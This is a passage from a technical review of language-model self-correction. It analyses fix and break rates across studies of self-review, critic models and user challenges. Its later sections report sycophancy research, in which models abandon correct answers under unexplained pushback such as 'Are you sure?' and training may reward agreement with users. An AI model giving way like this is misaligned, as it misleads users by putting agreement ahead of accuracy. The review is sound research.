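| "Wrong" | 32%: correct rejection in the paper, hit here | 2%: miss in the paper, false alarm here |
| "Correct" | 68%: false alarm in the paper, miss here | 98%: hit in the paper, correct rejection here |

The d′ of 1.67 stays the same, but the criterion changes from −1.34 to 1.34. The paper describes this as a strong bias toward saying yes, and it is also almost exactly the best criterion. Gemma's initial accuracy was 75.5%, and when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct about a third of the time, so the best criterion is ln(3.08 × 3)/1.67, or 1.33. A model should approve most of its answers if they are usually right and it often fails to correct the wrong ones.

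When Gemma then answered again, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The paper doesn't list the fixes and breaks, but its McNemar statistic of 202.3 implies about 310 fixes and 40 breaks, or a fix rate of roughly 17% and a break rate of under 1%. Gemma had just approved more than a third of the wrong answers it changed.

The researchers chose every token greedily, so random sampling can't explain the gain, but extra reasoning might. The first prompt forbade any explanation, and the answers were usually one to three tokens long. The second answers were often longer and included some reasoning. A neutral second request that also allowed explanation would show how much of the gain came from checking.

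The paper's most original finding is that Gemma's internal activations helped predict which of its changes would succeed, whereas its stated confidence did no better than chance. A classifier trained on activations from the line break just after the answer, before the request to verify appeared, was somewhat better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.61 (see the section on discrimination). That figure rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 when the wrong answers were not Gemma's own.

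Those activations also affect the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the answer to make it unreadable to Gemma, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about three quarters of the loss. Gemma's activations therefore contain some information about its errors that doesn't appear in its written output, although with an area of 0.61, that information is too weak to guide revision by itself.

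### Revising an answer or drawing a new one

Revision is only worthwhile if it does better than asking the question again. Tao and colleagues made this comparison on MalAlgoQA, the four-choice mathematical reasoning test on which people improved and models didn't. They ran each model ten times. For four of the five models, revised answers were not significantly different from newly generated ones, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were slightly but significantly worse. They report the same pattern for two later models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

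The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. This is weak evidence that they can detect errors, although Tao and colleagues take it as a sign that they can. As the section on controls showed, a model that merely answered each question afresh would produce a similar ratio, of at least p/(1 − p), where p is its initial accuracy. The five models' initial accuracies ranged from 75.0% to 94.8%, which gives minimum ratios of 3 to 18.

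To test repair separately, the researchers told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. A model that rules out its rejected answer and guesses among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large fixed 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%, both worse than guessing. Those two models may have repeated the rejected answer or switched to another tempting wrong one, and the fix rate doesn't distinguish the two.

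Even so, all five models were 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate with the signal than with ordinary self-revision. Much of the benefit came from protecting correct answers, because models kept 97% to 99.9% of them when told they were right. The prompts for ordinary revision also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work, which may have made the models more likely to change it.

Tao and colleagues' general explanation is that rereading a first answer adds no information about the truth, because the answer came from the question and the model. This is formally correct, but it would apply equally to working through a problem step by step, which clearly helps. A model has limited computation for each token it writes, and a second pass can draw out what the question already implies. Only measurement can show whether it does this better than a new attempt.

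Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, compared revision with a vote among several answers. They had small open models write eight solutions to each maths problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and took the most common final answer. On the 500 problems of MATH500, this beat a plain vote among eight solutions for all four models:

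| Model | One solution | Vote among eight | Refine, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2% | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8% | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 49.8% | 56.2% |

The comparison gives both methods the same number of solutions, but refinement takes 104 model calls per problem and the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the plain vote the same amount of computing, so the results don't show that refining is the better use of computing time.

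The critiques contributed little. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55.6% without them, so they account for only 2.4 points of its 28.6-point gain over the plain vote. Most of the gain came from repeated rewriting, which for a model that starts at 26% may include finishing incomplete solutions.

### Answers that are easy to check

Self-correction can help more on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which requires finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed set only requires reading through the formula. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

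They report the four outcomes as shares of all questions. The table below shows these shares converted into rates. Each cell gives the fix rate, then the break rate, with initial accuracy in brackets.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50%, 6% (35%) | 15%, 24% (17%) | 12%, 35% (28%) | 10%, 63% (10%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74%, 0% (76%) | 14%, 24% (29%) | 20%, 38% (35%) | 12%, 77% (11%) |
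| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68%, 0.5% (79%) | 22%, 7% (35%) | 11%, 8% (39%) | 17%, 63% (14%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58%, 0.7% (61%) | 24%, 25% (38%) | 27%, 23% (42%) | 19%, 52% (17%) |
| Gemini Pro | 100%, 0% (97%) | 9%, 0.5% (81%) | 25%, 3% (84%) | 16%, 27% (34%) |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their errors and broke almost none of their correct answers. DeepSeek's rates imply a d′ of at least 3.0, far above the values for BoolQ or trivia. The models received no outside information, so this is also the clearest evidence that a model can improve an answer just by rereading it.

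On Humanity's Last Exam, revision looks more like drawing new answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 77% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because so many of its first answers were wrong that even a low fix rate more than made up the loss. Fixes and breaks nearly cancelled out, as they would if the model had answered afresh and got a few different questions right by luck.

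Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH. Two other models rated how easy each subtask's answers are to check. Revision tended to help more on subtasks with easier-to-check answers (rank correlation 0.65) and on those that demanded more reasoning (correlation 0.54). These figures are approximate because the ratings come from models, and the study had no re-ask control to separate the effect of checking from that of extra reasoning.

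Revision can also lower scores on tasks with no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. A procedure that changes nearly every answer has no useful criterion for when to revise, and an evaluator can see this from how often answers change, before looking at accuracy.

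### Do stronger models fix a smaller share of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes an "accuracy–correction paradox", in which stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because the mistakes they still make are deeper. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) already cites this as a general finding. But the original comparison rests partly on DeepSeek fixing five of its 30 errors (16.7%), as the section on counting explained. The third model, Claude 3 Haiku, fixed 43 of 148 (29.1%), which is also within the uncertainty around DeepSeek's rate.

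A second test in the same paper supports the claim better. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its errors and Claude 60.8%, but DeepSeek fixed only 20.0%, and the intervals don't overlap. But the researcher attempted correction only on wrong answers, so the paper gives no break rate. Some of the fixes may also come from having several attempts.

The evidence on error depth is weaker. Each model classified its own mistakes, and 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the labels apparently cover only some of its errors. Telling DeepSeek where the error lay raised its fixes from five to eight by the paper's own counts, although the paper concludes that this information hurt all three models.

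Larger comparisons show no consistent relation between a model's accuracy or size and its fix rate. Across the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K, the rank correlation between initial accuracy and fix rate is 0.05. They also tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on three sets of questions, and the larger model had the higher fix rate in six of the nine comparisons. Among the models that Stav and colleagues tested, the most accurate had the lowest fix rate on open-ended BBEH but the highest on SAT, where every model fixed at least half of its errors.

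*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding the difficulty of the error constant. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a maths solution, another model planted a mistake such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued. On GSM8K, the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters then reached the right answer 9% to 12% of the time, compared with 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, 42% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 89% for DeepSeek-R1. Without a planted mistake, all of them scored between 88% and 96%.

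Stronger models thus seem better at repairing a given mistake, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to fix. Their fix rate can therefore rise or fall as models improve, and evaluators should measure it for the task in question rather than assume it falls.

### Reasoning models that check as they go

Self-correction can happen within a single response. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and they often reach an answer there and check it before committing to it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. They collected 3,427 responses from each model to problems from five maths sets, and used another model to find every point where a candidate answer appeared. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the 426 candidates they reviewed.

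More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one. That figure is a share of all the later passages, including those that followed a correct answer, so it is lower than the fix rate. If a fifth of the passages followed a wrong answer, 2% of the total would mean a fix rate of 10%.

Comparing each response's first candidate with its final answer is more useful. Checking raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so it fixed more answers than it broke, but it used 17% to 48% of the tokens. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find. The method counts only what happens after a complete answer, so it misses mistakes that a model catches midway through a solution. Silver and colleagues' experiment shows that DeepSeek-R1 can catch such mistakes, at least when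 they are planted.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of checking. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The benefit of long chains of thought therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good at correcting itself.

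A separate request to revise can still change the result after this internal checking. In Zhang's tests, five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) all gained accuracy on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points, and lost accuracy on BoolQ, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. Cut-off reasoning may explain some of the GSM8K gains. Zhang found that 650 of 1,319 first attempts by another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, reached the token limit before the reasoning was complete. The second pass may mostly let such a model finish its reasoning.

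## Critique by a reviewer model

When a separate reviewer checks an answer, revision can fail in three places. The reviewer may miss the error. If it raises a flag, the reviser (the model that has to act on the critique) may keep its answer anyway. And if the reviser does change the answer, the new one may also be wrong. The fix rate is the product of these three steps:

fix rate = share of wrong answers flagged × uptake of those flags × repair rate

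The first two factors multiply to the detection rate. Correct answers go through a similar chain:

break rate = share of correct answers flagged × uptake of those flags × share of changed answers that end wrong

If a question has only one right answer, the last factor is 100%, because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. Uptake has to be measured separately in each chain because a reviser may ignore false flags more often than justified ones.

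### One solver and three reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) followed every flag through this chain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the answer key. They were Flash-Lite itself, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After each rejection, Flash-Lite saw its solution and the critique and wrote one revision.

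| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Flagged wrong answers changed | 32 of 41 | 24 of 27 | 0 of 2 |
| Changed wrong answers fixed | 9 of 32 | 12 of 24 | none changed |
| Correct answers flagged | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Flagged correct answers broken | 3 of 18 | 0 of 1 | none flagged |
| Fix rate | 18.8% | 25.0% | 0% |
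| Break rate | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Final accuracy, from 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, but it also flagged more than a third of the correct answers. Its d′ was about 1.45 and its criterion was −0.33, so it flagged answers on fairly weak evidence. With a d′ of about 2.2 and a criterion of 0.96, gpt-oss-20b was more cautious and also appears to have been better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Under standard signal detection theory, a self-review strict enough to flag only one correct answer in 52 would have caught about 13 of the 48 errors, compared with 27 for gpt-oss-20b.

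The two reviewers clearly differ in criterion even in this small sample, but they may not differ in d′. If their verdicts are treated as independent, the approximate 95% interval for the gap in d′ runs from −0.3 to 1.8. The interval is wide because gpt-oss-20b's d′ depends heavily on a single false flag, and two more false flags would have lowered it to 1.7.

Another 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews hit a provider's usage limit and could not be parsed. Tanveer counted them as acceptances and points out that this can only lower the number of errors caught. But it may also have hidden false flags. Leaving these reviews out gives a d′ between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on how many of the 16 solutions were wrong.

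The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b (12 fixes and no breaks) is statistically significant. The 6-point gain from self-review is not, and neither is the difference between the two gains. Tanveer attributes the pattern to the reviewers' capability, but the reviewers also came from different model families, and three are too few to separate the two explanations. Llama-3.1-8B changed no answers and doubled token use.

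### False flags that did no harm

Self-review had a low break rate of 5.8%, mainly because Flash-Lite kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false flags. It changed the other three correct answers to wrong ones. In one case, the review of a geometry problem stated that there must be fewer circles than the solution had counted, and Flash-Lite changed the correct answer of 17 to 7. If it had broken all 18 falsely flagged answers and still made its nine repairs, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

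Flash-Lite changed 78% of the wrong answers that self-review flagged but only 17% of the correct answers it flagged, so what Tanveer calls "revision inertia" was not simply a reluctance to change answers. The whole procedure had a detection rate of 66.7% and a break rate of 5.8%, which give a d′ of about 2.0. The reviewer's verdicts alone give 1.45, so the reviser filtered out many of the reviewer's mistakes. The reviser may have judged the critiques on their merits, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same answer on those it could reliably solve. A re-ask control would help to distinguish these two explanations.

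*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested a pipeline with no such filter. A program flagged 540 of Llama-2-7B's answers to 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Of these, 473 were wrong and 67 were correct. The pipeline replaced each flagged answer with a new attempt, which fixed 58 of the wrong answers and broke 50 of the correct ones. The net gain of eight could easily be chance.

Hegde derives a useful break-even rule for flags. Let π be the reviewer's precision, the share of its flags that fall on wrong answers. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that end correct, and D the share of flagged correct answers that end wrong. Each flag then adds πR correct answers on average and removes (1 − π)D, so acting on flags raises accuracy only if

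π > D/(R + D)

In Hegde's pipeline, R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so the flags needed a precision of 85.9% to break even. They had 87.6%.

By the same rule, self-review's benefit depended on Flash-Lite's resistance to false flags. With R at 22% and D at 17%, self-review needed a precision of only 43% to break even, and it had 69%. If every false flag had broken an answer, it would have needed 82%, and the same flags would have lowered accuracy. So a reviewer that raises accuracy with one reviser may lower it with another that accepts more false flags.

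### Detection or repair as the weak link

Researchers disagree about which step limits revision. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) conclude that it is repair, because models often detect that an answer is wrong but fail to produce the right one. They tested five models on maths and science questions, using self-correction and debate among models. Across 14 combinations of model, method and question set, the share of changed answers that ended up wrong ranged from 53% to 94%. In the six combinations that used self-correction, it ranged from 65% to 89%.

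That conclusion depends on how many of the changed answers were originally correct. Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a "detection", even when the original was correct. They argue that this hardly matters because less than 2% of the changed answers were originally correct, but the accuracy figures in the same paper contradict this.

GPT-4.1 checked its own answers to the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond in three runs. It changed 126 of the 594 answers, and 83 of the new ones (65.87%) were wrong. The other 43 were all fixes, because each question has only one correct option. Accuracy still fell by 2.02 points, a net loss of 12 correct answers, so GPT-4.1 must have broken about 55 correct answers, or 44% of all the answers it changed.

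Unreadable replies could explain part of the loss. The published rates imply that the researchers left 12 answers out of their count of changes because the replies were unreadable. Even if those 12 account for the whole drop in accuracy, there must still have been as many breaks as fixes, which is 43, or 34% of the changes. Results for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B also conflict with the 2% figure. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 10 points, although 18 of its 159 changes were fixes. Unless unreadable replies caused that loss, it broke more than 18 answers, or over 11% of those it changed.

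Of GPT-4.1's 83 revisions that ended in a wrong answer, 55 were breaks and 28 were miscorrections. It repaired 43 of the 71 wrong answers it changed, or 61%. Its fix rate was about 22%, its break rate was about 14%, and its d′ was roughly 0.7. The main problem in this case was poor discrimination between correct and wrong answers. Miscorrections leave accuracy unchanged, so they couldn't have caused the loss.

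In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had already argued that models struggle more to find errors than to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the language model PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In the four tasks that people labelled, non-expert annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, found the exact step, or correctly reported no mistake, only 52.9% of the time.

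The researchers then gave a model the location of each mistake and had it continue from there. This improved accuracy on all five tasks and broke few answers that were already correct. The detection results are now out of date, however. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test on reasoning models and reports that they are beginning to identify their own errors.

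Newer evidence from chemistry suggests that detection is the weaker step. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, used a program to compare models' claims with scientific databases. When a claim failed the check, the program gave the model the database value and prompted it to answer again. Models then corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, depending on the type of claim. The share of errors that the program flagged varied far more, from 19% to 94%.

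Polat and colleagues combine these rates in an identity for the error rate after correction:

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ

Here e₀ is the initial error rate, r_d the share of errors that are flagged and acted on, r_p the share of those errors that are repaired, φ the share of correct claims that are flagged, and ρ the share of those flagged correct claims that then become wrong. The equation restates the earlier accuracy identity in terms of errors, with F = r_d r_p and B = φρ. For molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, r_d 82% and r_p 97%. If false flags did no harm, the identity predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

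The program flagged only 19% of errors in formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. Better repair would have changed little, because the program missed most of the errors.

### What the feedback contains

Much of the disagreement arises because revisers were given different information. In the chemistry study, the flag came with the right value, so the model only had to copy it. Fix rates are also high when a user's objection includes the correct answer, which the model can likewise copy. When a critique only flags a problem, the model has to find the correct answer itself.

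Polat and colleagues tested this difference with a second detector, which flagged a formation energy when repeated samples from the model disagreed. Together, the two detectors caught 94% to 95% of errors where the program could read the values, but accuracy did not improve. The second detector's flags did not include a database value, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. Some of those answers may have been correct before the flag, so 46% probably overstates the repair rate.

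The second detector also discriminated poorly. It flagged 94% of the formation energies given by Claude Sonnet 5, including 94% of the correct ones, so its d′ was about zero. It failed partly for this reason and partly because it gave the model no help in correcting the wrong answers.

Repair was even worse without an outside check. When models critiqued their own formation-energy answers, they fixed 35 and broke 55.

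Models accept a supplied reference value so readily that errors in the reference become more dangerous. A basic check on band gaps, an electrical property of materials, flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. Polat and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting either kind of value.

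Tyen's experiment falls between these extremes. The location of a mistake shows the reviser that there is an error and how much of the work to keep, but not what should replace the rest. This helps most when a solution goes wrong at one step of a routine procedure. In Hegde's sample, about two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, often because the model had correctly carried out the wrong plan. Another 17% had their first false equation in the first step, so at most 16% had a correct beginning that a repair could keep.

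Even complete and accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a repair. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words or specific words in set positions. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include first drafts that already met the requirements, so they aren't fix rates.

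To test revision separately from first drafting, the researchers gave different models the same drafts to revise to a required length. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time when revising drafts by Qwen3 14B, while Qwen3 14B succeeded 15.8% of the time on the same drafts. The feedback stated exactly how many words to add or remove, so the gap came from how the models acted on it. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

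The content of the feedback thus explains much of the difference between the chemistry results and ordinary critique, but the reviser's skill matters too. Whether detection or repair is the main limitation depends on the setting. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review caught 85% of errors, but Flash-Lite repaired only 28% of the wrong answers it then changed. With critiques from gpt-oss-20b, the same model repaired 50%. Those critiques may have been more useful, or gpt-oss-20b may have flagged errors that were easier to fix. The difference may also be chance, since the two rates are based on only 32 and 24 changed answers.

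### Reviewers that find too much

OpenAI's researchers had to balance missed errors against invented ones when they built CriticGPT in 2024. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of that code, noting whether each critique identified the planted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. The raters judged more consistently because they had a definite bug to look for.

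McAleese and colleagues chose each CriticGPT critique from 28 candidates by taking the one with the highest score. The score was the rating a model predicted contractors would give, plus a bonus for each passage the candidate criticized. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques improved on this trade-off by catching about as many bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer false ones.

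Both main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the results show how often a critique of faulty code included an invented problem, but not how often CriticGPT would flag correct code. The study also did not measure whether anyone fixed the code afterwards.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, did include correct code. They showed five models a task description with either a correct or a buggy program, and asked whether the program met the requirements. In one prompt they asked only for a verdict, and in another they also asked the model to explain and fix any problem it found. The table compares these prompts on the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. The d′ values were calculated for this report by adding half an answer to each cell.

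| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only → explain and fix | Buggy programs accepted, verdict only → explain and fix | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 2.6 → 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 0.8 → 0.5 |

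All five models rejected more programs of both kinds when they also had to explain and fix problems. Discrimination did not clearly improve for any of them, so the longer prompt mainly loosened the criterion. GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. (The paper treats correct code as the signal, so it calls these rejections "false negatives".)

About half of the explanations for rejecting correct code claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example of the program failing. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The study also did not test revision after the verdict, so it doesn't show how many correct programs a reviser would have broken.

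More thorough checking can cause false flags. Tyen and colleagues found that models were much worse at recognizing flawless solutions when they reasoned about every step separately than when they gave one verdict on the whole solution. They suggest that each extra check adds another chance of a false flag. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 46% of flawless 12-step solutions.

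### Better prompts and looser prompts

Changing the prompt can also improve discrimination. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find flaws planted in written explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenes. The hardest flaw to find was the omission of a premise that the judgment needed. The researchers compared three prompts on the same explanations. In the first, they asked only whether the reasoning contained an error. In the second, they defined the types of error to look for, and in the third, they also told the model to check for missing premises.

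| Prompt | Flawless explanations flagged | Omissions caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Error types defined | 20% | 79% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Told to check for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Defining the error types for the reviewer raised the share of omissions it caught from 31% to 79% without adding false flags. A looser criterion alone can't explain that, so the definitions must have made the reviewer better at telling errors from correct work.

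When told to check for missing premises, the model caught another 11% of omissions, but its false-flag rate rose from 20% to 50%. A looser criterion would also raise both rates. On the curve through the middle row, a reviewer with a false-flag rate of 50% should catch about 95% of omissions, so this prompt did slightly worse than loosening the criterion alone would have. The model also caught fewer contradictions (82% compared with 98%) and fewer invented details (80% compared with 99%). Park and colleagues give no intervals for these rates, so the fall in d′ from 1.65 to 1.28 may be due to chance, but the gain from defining the error types is much larger.

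That gain may be harder to achieve in practice. The prompt described the kinds of error the researchers had planted, and someone checking real work may not know which kinds to expect.

### A critic with a long memory

Repeated review can change a reviewer's standards even when its instructions stay the same. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and entered the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems. One copy of GPT-5.5-Pro wrote and revised each proof while another criticized it. The critic remembered its earlier reviews, but the system replaced it with a fresh copy every three rounds of review. A fresh copy also had to approve any proof that the critic accepted.

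On one problem, the ongoing critic accepted versions of the proof in seven rounds, but a fresh critic rejected all of them. The challenge's expert referees agreed that the proof was incomplete. The ongoing critic may have grown more lenient over repeated reviews, as the models in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiments did after a single completed check and repair.

Fresh critics made mistakes too. The system accepted another proof, which the referees rejected because it relied on a claim that its cited sources did not support. On a third problem, the critic rejected every version, though the referees judged the final proof correct apart from minor revisions. ProofCouncil produced acceptable proofs for six of the ten problems, at about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5-Pro solved four with a single request per problem, at about $12 per problem. The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution,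 because ProofCouncil could also consult other models and run calculations.

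## Challenges such as "are you sure?"

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives no reason for the challenge, whereas a reviewer usually explains what is wrong with an answer. Researchers study this kind of pushback with a three-turn test in which the model answers a question, a scripted user challenges the answer, and the model answers again. The challenge is the same whether the first answer was correct or wrong, so it cannot help the model tell which it was.

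Researchers first used the test to measure sycophancy. If a model drops a correct answer when given no new information, it seems to be putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The team also analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Because developers train models on such preferences, the team suggested that training may reward a model for giving way.

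In the challenge test, Sharma and colleagues counted how often models apologized for correct answers and how often they changed correct answers to wrong ones. Neither count covers questions a model first got wrong, so the results don't show how many errors the challenge fixed.

### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested ten models on seven classification tasks with five challenges, 67,640 conversations in all. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. The team called this loss the FlipFlop effect and treated it as a sign of sycophancy. But they also recorded how often correct and wrong answers changed, which is enough to calculate d′ and the criterion for each challenge:

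| Challenge | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | d′ | c | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | 0.29 | 0.65 | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | 0.33 | 0.51 | −8.1 points |
| User claims a PhD and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | 0.35 | −0.02 | −17.9 points |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | 0.31 | −0.21 | −22.8 points |
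| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | 0.38 | −0.30 | −22.9 points |

The wording moved the criterion by almost a full unit but left discrimination nearly the same. Discrimination was also very low, with a d′ of about 0.3. Under the standard theory, a model with 70% accuracy and that d′ could gain less than a tenth of a percentage point from revision, even with the best criterion. These figures average over models, which can make d′ look lower than it is for some of them. But the experiment had no re-ask control, so the d′ may also overstate how well the models spotted their errors.

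Using both counts makes differences between models easier to see. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model, changed similar shares of their correct answers (10.4% and 9.7%). But GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, while PaLM changed only 12.5%, mostly keeping its answers whether they were right or wrong.

Three of the tasks had only two labels, so every changed wrong answer became correct. The average fix rates on these tasks were 37.4%, 50.7% and 58.6%, and the corresponding break rates were 33.0%, 48.1% and 49.2%, which gives break-even accuracies between 51% and 54%. Laban and colleagues had dropped any model that scored less than 5 points above chance on a task, which means below 55% when there are two labels. At the average rates, a challenge would therefore lower the accuracy of every remaining model.

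### Progressive and regressive changes

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) called a change from a wrong answer to a correct one progressive, and the reverse regressive. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on maths and medical questions, with objections that ranged from plain contradiction to an invented citation. They found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, made up of 43.52% progressive and 14.66% regressive changes.

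Both percentages are shares of all 15,345 scored replies, so they are not fix and break rates, but they do set lower limits on those rates. At least 43.52% of the first answers must have been wrong, which leaves at most 56.48% correct, so the break rate was at least 26%. By the same reasoning, the fix rate was at least 51%. The objections raised accuracy on these replies by 28.9 points, the difference between the two shares, although a reader who saw only the headline figure of 58% would probably expect a large loss.

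*FIGS* (2026), which describes a later sycophancy benchmark, criticizes the combined rate for putting warranted and unwarranted changes under one label. A model scores as sycophantic whether it corrects itself after a valid objection or gives in to an empty one.

Some recent studies avoid that problem by counting only broken answers, but this means they cannot measure a fix rate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 questions that every model in the study first answered correctly. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, discards every multi-turn trial in which the first answer was wrong.

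Studies of this kind can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B's break rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured 60.5% before that stage and 63.8% after it, and concluded that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They used different questions and stronger objections, which probably explains much of the gap. Without fix rates, neither study can show whether training made the model worse at detecting its errors or only more likely to change its answers. Similarly, the 0.6% break rate that Blank and colleagues got by swapping the preferred and rejected replies could reflect better error detection or only fewer changed answers.

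### When a challenge should change an answer

If a challenge is equally likely after a correct answer and a wrong one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule it does not change the probability that the answer is wrong. Such a challenge cannot justify a change that the model's uncertainty did not already justify. It can still be a good reason to check the answer again, which may turn up new evidence.

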